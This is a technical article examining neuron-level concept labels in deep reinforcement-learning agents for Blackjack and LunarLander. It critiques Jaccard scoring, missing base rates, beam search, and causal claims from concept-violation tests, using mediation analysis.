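# Concept labels for neurons in reinforcement-learning agents: do they predict behaviour across discrete and continuous actions?

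## What does it mean to explain a neuron in a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number that scores the result, and repeats. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over many rounds. In most current work, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. Even a small network is hard to interpret because one with eight inputs, three layers of 64 units and four outputs has about nine thousand adjustable numbers, with no labels to explain them.

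One line of research labels individual neurons in a trained network with short logical formulas about the agent's situation, such as "the left leg touches the ground AND the right leg touches the ground". It is an open question whether these labels help predict what the agent will do, and whether they still help when the agent uses a different type of action or acts in a different environment.

### A lander and its network

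In one reinforcement-learning task, an agent has to land a small spacecraft on a pad. At every time step the agent reads eight numbers that describe the craft (the state) and decides which engine to fire (the action). The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls when it tilts or burns fuel. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value V(s) as the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a now and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy network outputs actions or their probabilities, and a value network outputs V or Q.

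Both kinds of network are stacks of layers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the eight state numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often the rectifier, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that state. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, up to the output. The layers between the state numbers and the output are called hidden layers, and nobody assigned their neurons a meaning in advance.

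Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a lander agent of this sort and then looked for meanings in its neurons. Neuron 5, a good running example, has a label that roughly means "the craft is to the right of the pad". When the craft was at horizontal position 0.27, right of the pad, the neuron's activation was 4.00 and the agent fired its left engine.

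### Blackjack and LunarLander

Jiang and colleagues used two small environments from Gymnasium, a library of standard test problems. One is the card game *Blackjack*, where the state consists of three numbers: the player's current sum, the dealer's one visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11 without taking the sum over 21. The agent can "stick" (stop drawing) or "hit" (take another card). It gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The deck is infinite, so remembering past cards doesn't help. At most 360 different states call for a decision, so a person can check the agent's whole policy against a chart.

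In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the agent tries to land a spacecraft. The eight state variables are the spacecraft's two coordinates, two velocities, angle, angular velocity, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. In the default version, the agent chooses one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. A landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and each leg on the ground adds 10. An episode counts as solved at 200 points.

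The continuous version replaces the discrete actions with two real numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine's throttle and one for the side boosters, though the engines do not respond to every value in that range. Gymnasium's documentation bases the on/off default on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, by which the best plan is to fire an engine at full throttle or not at all. The lander is therefore a fairly undemanding test of whether the action format matters, since an ideal agent with throttles would use them much like switches.

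### Two ways of picking an action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. It is a value network with one output unit for every possible action; their video games had between 4 and 18. One pass through the network scores all the actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score, apart from some random moves that it makes during training in order to explore. After a step, training nudges the score of the chosen action towards

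r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted score of the best action a′ in the next state s′.

In a DQN, the value network is also the policy, which affects how to interpret a neuron. A neuron in the last hidden layer adds its activation, times a weight, to each action's score. Jiang and colleagues report a Blackjack neuron, number 28, that is active for sums of 17 to 21, with a weight of 0.37 towards "stick" and 0.16 towards "hit". With a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activation was 2.04, so it added about 0.75 to the score for "stick" and 0.33 to the score for "hit", a difference of 0.43 in favour of sticking. Their neuron 13 is active for weak hands of 6 to 10, with weights of −0.81 for "stick" and −0.35 for "hit". It lowers both scores but still favours hitting, because it lowers "stick" more and only the gap between the scores decides the action.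 The part the two scores share reflects how good the hand is.

The maximum is also why a DQN needs a finite set of actions. The agent has to find the best action both when it acts and inside the training formula. With four engines, that means comparing four numbers. A throttle has a continuous range of settings, so the agent can't compare them one by one. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that it would have to solve an optimisation problem at every time step, which is too slow with large networks. Dividing the range into a few settings becomes less practical as the number of joints and the precision required increase. Two throttles with three settings each give only nine possible actions, which a DQN could handle easily, but an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 3^7 = 2,187, and fine control needs many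 more than three settings. Murphy lists several workarounds, including the one Lillicrap and colleagues chose, which is to train a second network to output the best action directly.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) doesn't require a maximum over actions. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train a policy network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. If the actions are discrete, the network produces one number per action, and a softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. If the actions are continuous, such as throttle settings, the network outputs the mean of a bell curve for each throttle, and the agent draws the setting from that curve.

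Training makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if worse. To keep each update from going too far, the method removes the incentive to push the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one outside a fixed band. A band of 0.8 to 1.2 worked best on seven simulated robot tasks.

To judge whether an action did better than expected, a PPO agent also learns a value V(s), the return it expects from state s. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues kept the policy and value networks separate. A neuron in such a value network influences the policy during training but has no effect on the agent's actions afterwards. Anyone who labels a neuron in a PPO agent therefore needs to say which network it is in.

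### A continuous state is not a continuous action

Authors use "continuous" to describe both states and actions, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The pairing of methods with formats below follows *RL Algorithms*, the compatibility table for Stable Baselines3, a software library that implements both.

| Environment | State | Action | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | three whole numbers | menu of two | DQN or PPO |
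| LunarLander, default | six real numbers, two yes-or-no values | menu of four | DQN or PPO |
| LunarLander, continuous version | the same eight variables | two real numbers | PPO, not DQN |

The two versions of the paper by Jiang and colleagues differ on this point. The first, from February 2025, claims a result for a PPO agent with continuous actions but gives no figures for it. The later revision, from which the neurons above come, reports results on "both continuous and discrete environments". The continuous environment is LunarLander and the discrete one is Blackjack, but in both Jiang and colleagues trained DQN agents, which choose from a discrete set of actions. "Continuous" in the revision therefore describes what the agent observes, not how it acts.

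### Where concept labels come from

The idea of labelling neurons automatically comes from image recognition. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched each unit in networks that classify photographs with a visual concept. They pooled several image collections in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where an object, part, material or colour appears. They counted a unit as on wherever its activation was in its own top half per cent, and compared that area with the area marked for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. Researchers who count states instead of pixels usually call it the Jaccard score. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold.

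Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to study single units. They used a rotation to replace the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them, which loses no information and leaves the network able to classify just as well. The number of distinct concepts that had a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. In that layer, at least, individual units matched human concepts far better than random mixtures did.

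Single-word labels were crude. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and labels for agents now take this form. One unit that the older method had labelled "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports ground, but not to football fields. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, so even long formulas left most of the behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 of the image neurons by hand and judged that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

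Mu and Andreas then used the labels to edit inputs in ways that changed the networks' outputs. In a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, they found a neuron that is active when the second sentence contains "nobody" and that makes the network more likely to output "contradiction". The network correctly accepted that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly output "contradiction". Jiang and colleagues also test their agents by editing an input according to a neuron's label and observing the output. But Mu and Andreas cautioned that explanations of single neurons cannot by themselves establish "definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

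Explaining neurons in agents poses a particular difficulty because nobody has labelled the states of, for example, a lander with concepts. Jiang and colleagues create a vocabulary of concepts by splitting each state variable into intervals at the points where the agent's value estimates shift.

### Four claims about a label

The claim that a label explains a neuron can mean any of four things, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

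1. Match: the neuron is on in the states where the label is true, and off in the others.
2. Influence: the neuron's activation makes a difference to the action.
3. Prediction: a person who knows the label can tell how the action will change when the label becomes false.
4. Transfer: such predictions still come true in a setting other than the one where the label was chosen, for instance with another action format or in another environment.

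The Jaccard score measures only how well a neuron's label matches the states in which the neuron is on. Neuron 19 of the lander agent has the label "both legs touch the ground" and a score of 0.984 out of a maximum of 1. If its weights to the four engine scores were all equal, it would raise all four by the same amount and never change the agent's choice, but its Jaccard score would still be 0.984. A neuron can also change many decisions even though its label covers only some of the states in which it is on. Establishing influence requires changing the neuron and checking whether the action changes.

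A neuron's label can predict part of what an agent does, as neuron 5 shows. When Jiang and colleagues moved the craft from 0.27 to −0.24, across to the left of the pad, the neuron's value dropped from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. A reader of the label "right of the pad" could have predicted that the left engine would stop, but might well have expected, wrongly, that the right engine would take over by symmetry. Moving the craft also changes the input to every neuron in the first layer, so a prediction could be correct even if neuron 5 had no effect on the agent's action. A correct prediction therefore supports an explanation of the neuron only alongside evidence that the neuron influences the action.

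An explanation transfers only if all of this also holds with a different output layer or environment. For continuous throttles, we must restate the forecast before testing it, because "the left engine stops" becomes a claim about how much the throttle value changes.

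## How does a neuron get its label, and how good is the match?

Jiang and colleagues label a neuron by having a program combine yes-or-no statements about the state, called atomic concepts, into formulas. The program keeps the formula that comes closest to being true in exactly the states where the neuron is on. The result depends on where continuous variables are divided into intervals, what counts as "on", how the program scores a match, and how many formulas it tries.

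### Turning numbers into yes-or-no statements

In Blackjack, each sum the player can hold is a concept, as is each card the dealer can show, and one more concept covers the usable ace. The lander's position, speed and angle are real numbers, so each atomic concept is a function C(s) that equals 1 if a variable lies in a certain interval and 0 otherwise. One example is "height between 0 and 0.52".

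In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues chose the intervals by hand, and they named this as a limitation. For the value-based intervals of the revision, they collect 100,000 steps of play and compute V(s) for the states, which for a DQN is the highest of the action scores. Then, for one state variable at a time, they look for the threshold τ that best separates high-value states from low-value ones. The quantity they maximise is the variance reduction:

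VR(τ) = Var(V) − [ (n_L / n) · Var_L(V) + (n_R / n) · Var_R(V) ]

Here n is the number of states, n_L and n_R are the numbers on either side of the threshold, and Var_L and Var_R are the variances of V on each side. Suppose four states, in order of height, have values of 10, 12, 50 and 52, with a variance of 401. A cut in the middle leaves a variance of 1 on each side, so it reduces the variance by 400. A cut after the first state reduces it by only 147. The program therefore cuts in the middle, then repeats the procedure within each piece.

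More cuts always fit the values more closely, so the number of cuts has to be limited. Jiang and colleagues replaced each state's value with the average of its interval and measured the mean squared error for different numbers of intervals, K. The error fell steeply up to K = 4 and slowly after that, so they divided each of the six continuous variables into four intervals. With the two leg sensors, this gives 26 atomic concepts.

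| Variable | Cuts between the four intervals |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position (X), with the pad at 0 | −0.02, 0.12, 0.23 |
| Height (Y) | 0.52, 0.91, 1.37 |
| Horizontal velocity (Vx) | −0.61, −0.34, 0.48 |
| Vertical velocity (Vy) | −0.66, −0.48, 0.07 |
| Angle (θ) | −0.08, 0.07, 0.13 |
| Angular velocity (ω) | 0.00, 0.004, 0.09 |

X1 is the leftmost interval of the horizontal position and X4 the rightmost, and the other variables follow the same pattern.

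This improves on thresholds picked by eye, but it puts the cuts where the agent's prospects change, which need not be where its best action changes. A craft 0.3 to the left of the pad may have about the same value as one 0.3 to the right, yet the two need opposite corrections. The horizontal cuts put everything left of −0.02 into a single interval, X1, but divide the right side into three. Jiang and colleagues describe X1 as the "far-left region", although it begins almost at the centre of the pad. They also call the third interval of vertical velocity "stable hovering", although it includes a craft falling at 0.4. These descriptions are less precise than the intervals themselves, so it is safer to rely on the numbers.

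### Scoring a match

Jiang and colleagues recorded the activations in the last hidden layer on a separate set of 10,000 states. A neuron counts as on in a state if its activation is above zero. Their published activations include negative numbers, so they must have measured them before the rectifier. They skipped any neuron that was on in fewer than 5 per cent of the states.

Each neuron now has a column of ones and zeros, and so does each formula. The Jaccard score compares the two columns. An invented example with eight states shows how a compound formula can win:

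| State | Left leg down | Right leg down | Activation after the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 3.1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 2.8 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 2.2 |
| 4 | yes | no | 0 |
| 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| 6 | no | yes | 0 |
| 7 | no | no | 0.3 |
| 8 | no | no | 0 |

The neuron is on in states 1, 2, 3 and 7. "Left leg down" is true in states 1 to 5. The neuron is on and the label is true in three states, and at least one of these holds in six, so the score is 3/6 = 0.50. "Right leg down" scores 3/5 = 0.60. "Left leg AND right leg" is true only in states 1 to 3, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75, and "left leg OR right leg" scores 3/7 = 0.43. The AND formula scores highest because it excludes the states with only one leg down. If the craft always landed on both legs at once, there would be no such states, and all four formulas would score the same.

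The remaining error is state 7, where the neuron is barely on. The Jaccard score gives an activation of 0.3 the same weight as one of 3.1. An ordinary correlation between the activations and the AND formula would be 0.98, because the 0.3 hardly affects it.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a label, using neurons from vision and language networks. In one test they deleted half of the places where the correct concept was marked as present, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In a second test they doubled the number of such places at random, to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests. The Jaccard score dropped for 94 per cent of neurons in the first and nearly all of them in the second, and only four other scores passed both. Recall, the share of a neuron's active inputs that fit the label,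 never dropped in the second test. Researchers who show people a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether a label fits are in effect measuring recall, so they can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better label.

The Jaccard score is a reasonable choice, but not the best available. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on neurons whose correct concept was already known, and found that correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones more reliably. Correlation scored 0.88 and Jaccard 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suspect that Jaccard loses useful information by reducing activations to on or off.

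### Searching for the best formula

With 26 concepts there are too many formulas to try by hand, so Jiang and colleagues use beam search, as Mu and Andreas did for images and sentences. In the first round, the program joins every concept with every other by AND or OR, adds the negations, scores everything and keeps the ten best formulas. In each later round, it extends the previous round's ten by one concept, or negates them, and again keeps the ten best. They cap the length of a formula at five. Five rounds produce roughly 3,500 candidates per neuron.

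Beam search is fast because it never goes back to a formula it has dropped, but this also means it can miss the best one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring formula and compared it with beam search on three image networks, using a set of concepts that often overlap. Beam search missed the best formula for 9, 23 and 39 per cent of the neurons, mostly where the best one used AND or AND NOT. The best formulas scored only slightly higher. In the network with 9 per cent, the average score for the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077. Most of the replaced formulas contained different concepts, however, so a label's meaning can change more than its score.

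The lander's concepts overlap in every state, because each state falls into one interval for each of the six variables. Such overlap is hard for beam search, but the lander has far fewer concepts than the 1,198 visual concepts in La Rosa and Gilpin's hardest test. Their counting rule gives about 650 million formulas for the lander, each with up to five concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. An ordinary computer can score all of these on 10,000 states within hours, so there is little reason here to accept a label that may not be the best.

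### The published labels

The revision gives these labels and scores for eight neurons:

| Neuron | Label | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack 28 | sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 0.92 |
| Blackjack 17 | dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.89 |
| Blackjack 6 | sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 |
| Blackjack 13 | sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.79 |
| Blackjack 60 | ((no usable ace AND sum is 20) OR sum is 21) AND dealer shows 10 | 0.60 |
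| LunarLander 41 | ((ω1 OR Vx3) AND NOT right leg) OR Vx4 OR Y4 | 0.999 |
| LunarLander 19 | left leg AND right leg | 0.984 |
| LunarLander 9 | (left leg OR X1) AND NOT Y4 | 0.840 |

These scores are much higher than those for image networks, where Mu and Andreas found an average of about 0.1. Part of the gap comes from the task, because a lander has only eight inputs while a photograph has many thousands, and the lander's leg sensors give the network exactly the concepts that appear in the labels.

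Several labels make sense to anyone who knows the game. Neuron 6 is off mainly when the player holds 9, 10 or 11, when one more card can't take the sum over 21 and may well bring it close. Its weight towards "hit" is −0.19, so when the neuron is off, it no longer counts against drawing.

Others fit their published descriptions less well. Jiang and colleagues print neuron 60's formula without the outer brackets, and the table above groups its terms in the order the search builds formulas. They interpret the neuron as marking "almost-lost situations", but a hand of 21 cannot lose, and a hand of 20 loses only to 21. The formula's score of 0.60 also means that it and the neuron disagree in two of every five states where at least one of them is on.

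Neuron 41 has the highest score of all. Its formula doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' description of it as a monitor of "high-energy" states, with great height or great speed. Vx3 covers horizontal velocities from −0.34 to 0.48, so a craft that hangs motionless just above the pad satisfies the label.

The label of neuron 9 could mislead readers in a subtler way. La Rosa and Gilpin found formulas with clauses that the data don't test, such as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" in a collection where no ball pit appears in a dining room. A reader might conclude that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but there is no evidence for this. The label of neuron 9 has the same form. No craft touches the ground at the height of Y4, so "NOT Y4" restricts only the X1 part, and "Left leg OR (X1 AND NOT Y4)" would get the same score.

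It is also unclear where Y4 begins. Jiang and colleagues start it at a height of 0.91 in their text, but their table of thresholds has Y3 starting there and Y4 starting at 1.37. The difference is nearly a third of the height range. A craft at height 1.1 on the left side is outside the label of neuron 9 according to the text and inside it according to the table, so anyone testing the label has to settle this first. Neuron 28 has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The table includes a sum of 17, the text begins above 17, and the first version gives 18 to 21.

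### What would an empty label score?

The formula "left leg down OR NOT left leg down" is true in every state, so it has no content. Its Jaccard score is the fraction of states in which the neuron is on. In the eight-state example that is 4/8 = 0.50, the same as for "left leg down". If a neuron is on in 95 per cent of states, the empty formula scores 0.95.

The search can build such formulas itself, so the winning score for a neuron that is usually on will rarely be low. The method's filter removes neurons that are on too rarely, but not those that are on almost all the time. A published score should therefore include the neuron's base rate, the share of states in which the neuron is on. Jiang and colleagues don't give base rates.

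Mu and Andreas give an example of the problem from their network for comparing sentences. Unit 473 has the highest score among the examples they print, 0.586, but they marked it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which is true of nearly every pair of sentences. The printed neurons they could interpret score between 0.12 and 0.47.

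La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found the same thing more systematically. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a label for each range. They also ran the search on untrained networks, whose neurons can't have learned any concept, and kept getting labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost any photograph. In a trained network, 93 per cent of the weakest ranges got default labels like these. Yet the weakest ranges scored 0.27 on average, against 0.09 for the strongest ranges, where the labels were specific. An untrained lander network would provide a similar baseline with almost no extra work.

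Some of the missing base rates for the Blackjack neurons can be calculated from the rules of the game, because an infinite deck fixes the odds of every hand. About 88 per cent of opening hands have a sum other than 9, 10 or 11, and the share rises slightly when later draws are included. The label of neuron 6 is therefore true in at least 88 per cent of states in ordinary play. Since its score is 0.89, the neuron must be on and its label true in at least 0.89 × 88, or 78, per cent of all states. An empty label would therefore score at least 0.78.

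Neuron 17 has the same score, but here the score is much stronger evidence for the label. The dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10 in seven deals out of thirteen, and somewhat more often across the states in play, because a sensible agent draws more cards against a strong dealer. By the same arithmetic, the neuron can be on in at most about two-thirds of states, so an empty label would score well below 0.89.

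The contrast is sharper when we score the off states by how well "the label is false" matches "the neuron is off". This score is still at least 0.8 for neuron 17 but at most 0.56 for neuron 6. So two labels with identical published scores differ greatly in how well they separate on from off, and a test that makes a label false depends on that separation.

By this check, neuron 41's match is real, despite its suspiciously high score of 0.999. Neuron 19, the detector for both legs, passed the 5 per cent filter, so both legs must be on the ground in at least about 5 per cent of states. Neuron 41's label is false in nearly all of those states, so the neuron can be on in at most about 95 per cent of states, and an empty label would score no more than 0.95.

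It is unclear how much of the formula is needed. Apart from rare cases of fast sliding, the label is false only when the right leg is on the ground, or when the craft is in the air, drifting left faster than 0.34 and turning in the positive direction. The label "NOT right leg" might match the neuron nearly as well. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. Listing the best formula at each length would show whether the last three concepts improve the match enough to justify including them.

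Oikarinen and colleagues' two tests don't protect against any of this. Their test for broad labels doubles the number of inputs where a concept is true, which is impossible if the concept is already true for more than half of the inputs. The Jaccard score's good results in these tests apply to neurons that are on rarely or moderately often, as is usual in image networks. Using correlation would reveal the empty label, because a column that never varies doesn't correlate with anything.

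### Scoring a label on states that the search has not used

Jiang and colleagues placed the cuts using one set of states and analysed the neurons using another. Their search picks the formula that scores highest on the 10,000 states in the second set, and they describe no third set for scoring the chosen formula. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data for that final score, since the highest score among thousands of candidates is partly due to chance.

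The error is probably small. With 10,000 independent states, a score near 0.9 would vary by about 0.003 by chance, and picking the best of 3,500 formulas might add 0.01. But states from the same landing resemble one another. A landing takes some hundreds of steps, so 10,000 consecutive states would cover only a few dozen landings, and the chance variation could be several times larger. That still wouldn't bring a score of 0.98 near 0.5, but it could change which of two close formulas scores higher.

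A stricter check is to test a label on newly generated inputs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did this for image networks by generating pictures from each candidate label and counting how many activated the neuron above the level that only 1 per cent of ordinary pictures reach. For one neuron, 98 per cent of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" passed, compared with 26 per cent for "small round beards", although both labels came from pictures that activated the neuron strongly. The average rate over all labels in one network was 73 per cent without this step and 86 per cent with it. Some of that gain is automatic, because Ji and colleagues discard the labels with below-average rates and then average the rest.

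The check also misses labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", every generated black cat will activate it and the label will pass. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias towards narrow labels in evaluations that rely on generated inputs. The bias is easier to avoid with a lander than with photographs, because a simulator can produce any number of states where the label is true and states where it is false, and a researcher can count the neuron's errors on both.

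### The vocabulary limits the label

A label can only contain concepts that are in the vocabulary, as Mu and Andreas point out. A better score or a more thorough search therefore cannot make up for a missing concept. One of their image neurons responds to vertical rails, but their data had no concept for rails, so the neuron got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

The lander's vocabulary has a gap of this kind. Every atomic concept concerns one variable, but most of what a pilot cares about involves two, such as moving towards the pad or falling too fast for the height. A neuron can respond to a weighted sum of position and velocity, which produces a slanted boundary that the formula can only approximate with a few rectangular blocks. Some neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things, such as neuron 41 with its chain of ORs, may be responding to one simple relation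 that the vocabulary can't express.

Neurons 5, 19 and 41 have different labels in the two versions of the paper. In the first version, which used hand-made intervals, the label of neuron 5 was true if the craft was tilted above 0.15. It was also true if the craft was outside the strip from −0.25 to 0, was not tilted below −0.15, and either had a horizontal velocity between −0.4 and 0.2 or was between 0.25 and 0.4 to the right. In the revision, the concept X4, a position more than 0.23 to the right, dominates the label. Jiang and colleagues report the same activations for the same two positions in both versions, so this is almost certainly the same neuron. Yet for a level craft drifting slowly at position −0.3, left of the pad, the first label is true and X4 is false, so a reader would expect the neuron to be on according to the first label and off according to the second.

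## When violating a concept changes the action, did the labelled neuron cause it?

A label can match its neuron almost perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on what the agent does. Jiang and colleagues use concept violation to connect labels with behaviour. They change the state so that a neuron's label goes from true to false, run the network on the new state, and record the neuron's activation and the agent's action.

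### The four published violations

They report three such changes in Blackjack and one in LunarLander. None of the Blackjack hands has a usable ace.

| Neuron | Label, shortened | State before | State after | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack 28 | sum is 17 or more | 20 against a 9 | 14 against a 9 | 2.04 → −1.03 | stick → hit |
| Blackjack 13 | sum is 10 or less | 6 against a 9 | 17 against a 9 | 2.04 → −6.89 | hit → stick |
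| Blackjack 17 | dealer shows 7 or more | 15 against a 9 | 15 against a 5 | 1.07 → −0.92 | hit → stick |
| LunarLander 5 | craft is right of 0.23 | position 0.27 | position −0.24 | 4.00 → −4.48 | left engine → main engine |

In each case the activation fell below zero, so the rectifier set it to zero and the neuron contributed nothing to the action scores. The action also changed each time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the test confirms their explanations as "causal rather than correlational".

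The test has several strengths. The experimenter deliberately violates the concept, and the neuron could have stayed on, whereas a Jaccard score measures how well a label fits states that happened to come up in play. The results are also described in terms of cards, positions and actions, which a user of the agent understands. Jiang and colleagues chose simple environments so that they could compare their explanations with established optimal policies.

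Changing the state also has an advantage over altering the network or its input directly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied saliency maps for agents that play Atari video games. These are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. Researchers usually make them by blurring or masking pixels, which can produce pictures that the game would never draw, and a network's output on such pictures may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state and let the game draw the screen. The Blackjack violations have the same advantage, since every hand in the table comes up in ordinary games.

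### What four successes out of four can support

If a fraction p of all possible violations changed the action, the chance of four changes in a row would be p⁴. This is about 2.5 per cent when p = 0.40, so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from 0.40 to 1. The lower bound holds only if Jiang and colleagues drew the neurons and states at random, but they looked for neurons that were critical for particular actions and don't say how they chose the states.

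Blackjack shows how much the choice of state matters, because the best play is known for every hand. Guo charts the best play for an infinite deck in *Optimizing Blackjack Playing Strategy with “Lucky Bucks”*. The chart includes doubling the bet, which Gymnasium's game doesn't allow, but a player who can't double should hit on all the doubling hands without an ace.

Lowering a hand of 20 to any sum from 4 to 16 makes neuron 28's label false. The best action switches from "stick" to "hit" in 107 of the 130 combinations of new sum and dealer's card. It remains "stick" in the other 23, including a hand of 14 against a dealer's 5. So if the dealer in the published example had shown a 5 instead of a 9, the same change of hand would have made the label false without giving a good agent any reason to act differently.

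The results for the other two neurons depend even more on the state. Raising a hand from 6 to 11 makes neuron 13's label false, but hitting is still the best action whatever card the dealer shows. Replacing the dealer's 9 with a 5 changes the best action only for hands of 12 to 16, five of the 18 possible sums. Jiang and colleagues write that violating a label consistently switches the neuron off and alters the decision. The decision does change in their examples, but an agent that plays well can't change its decision every time a label is violated.

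### The new state reaches every neuron

The main objection to the test is that a new hand or a new position can alter any activation in the network, not only the labelled neuron's.

Under the published labels, changing the hand from 6 to 17 makes neuron 13's label false, but it also makes neuron 28's label, "sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21", true. Neuron 28 favours sticking. The agent's switch to "stick" could therefore come from neuron 13 turning off, from neuron 28 turning on, or from some of the 59 neurons in the same layer for which the revision prints no label.

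The lander example has the same problem. Moving the craft to −0.24 puts it in X1, the leftmost interval. That makes neuron 9's label, "(left leg OR X1) AND NOT Y4", true unless the craft is very high up. Neuron 9 may therefore cause the agent to fire the main engine. Jiang and colleagues also name neuron 41 among the three that contribute most to the left engine's score, but its label doesn't include horizontal position. If that label is right, neuron 41 stays on when the craft moves.

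Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling for an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things. One of their examples is teleporting a game character to a new position, which is very close to what Jiang and colleagues do with the lander.

In Blackjack, the results can also be predicted without the neurons. Guo's chart gives all six actions in the table: stick on 20 and 17, hit on 6, hit on 14 or 15 against a 9, and stick on 15 against a 5. *Optimizing Blackjack Strategy with Reinforcement Learning*, a student report, describes an agent whose choices nearly matched such a chart after a million training iterations. Any agent that has learned the game will produce the same three changes of action, whatever its neurons respond to. Blackjack's known optimal policy helps in checking whether an explanation is sensible,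 but it also makes it hard to show that a particular neuron is responsible for an action.

### Total effect and mediated effect

Statisticians separate these possibilities with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the method to language models, with mediators that included single neurons. It edited the gender in a text and measured how much of the resulting change in the model's gender bias passed through each mediator.

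For a Blackjack agent, let Y be the score for "stick" minus the score for "hit". The agent sticks if Y is positive and hits if it is negative. Write s for the original state, s′ for the state after the violation, and N(s) for the neuron's ordinary activation in state s, after the rectifier. Y(s, n) is the gap when the network receives state s while the experimenter holds this one neuron at the value n. Then:

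Total effect = Y(s′, N(s′)) − Y(s, N(s))

Mediated effect = Y(s, N(s′)) − Y(s, N(s))

A violation test measures only the total effect, which compares two ordinary runs of the network. For the mediated effect, the hand stays at 20, but the neuron takes the activation it would have had with a hand of 14. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research that intervenes on the parts of neural networks, calls this the "indirect effect", as do most of the papers it covers.

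*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network in which the input can reach the output only through a set of concept representations. A DQN has no such bottleneck. When violating a concept changes the action, the 64 neurons of the DQN's last hidden layer together carry the whole effect, but any one of them, including the labelled neuron, may carry most of it or none.

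Fortunately, the last hidden layer is the easiest place to measure this. Each of its neurons only adds its activation, times a weight, to each score, so the formula for one neuron reduces to

Mediated effect = (w_stick − w_hit) · (N(s′) − N(s)),

where w_stick and w_hit are its two output weights. Adding up the mediated effects of all 64 neurons gives exactly the total effect. In earlier layers the parts need not add up so neatly, because later neurons combine their inputs and switch on and off.

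### How strongly the Blackjack neurons push

Jiang and colleagues publish the output weights of the three Blackjack neurons, so we can calculate each mediated effect by multiplying the difference between a neuron's two weights by its activation. On a hand of 20, neuron 28 shifts the gap by 0.43 towards "stick", as the earlier example showed. Neuron 13 has a weight difference of −0.46 and the same activation of 2.04, so it shifts the gap by 0.94 towards "hit". Neuron 17 has a weight difference of −0.12 and an activation of 1.07, so it shifts the gap by 0.13 towards "hit". In all three violated states the neuron is off, so its effect on the gap disappears.

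Whether losing that push changes the action depends on the size of the gap between the actions' scores. Jiang and colleagues don't publish the network's gaps. But a DQN's scores are estimates of expected reward, so in a well-trained network they should be close to the true values, which follow from the game's rules. By default, the blackjack environment in Farama's Gymnasium gives no bonus for an opening hand of 21.

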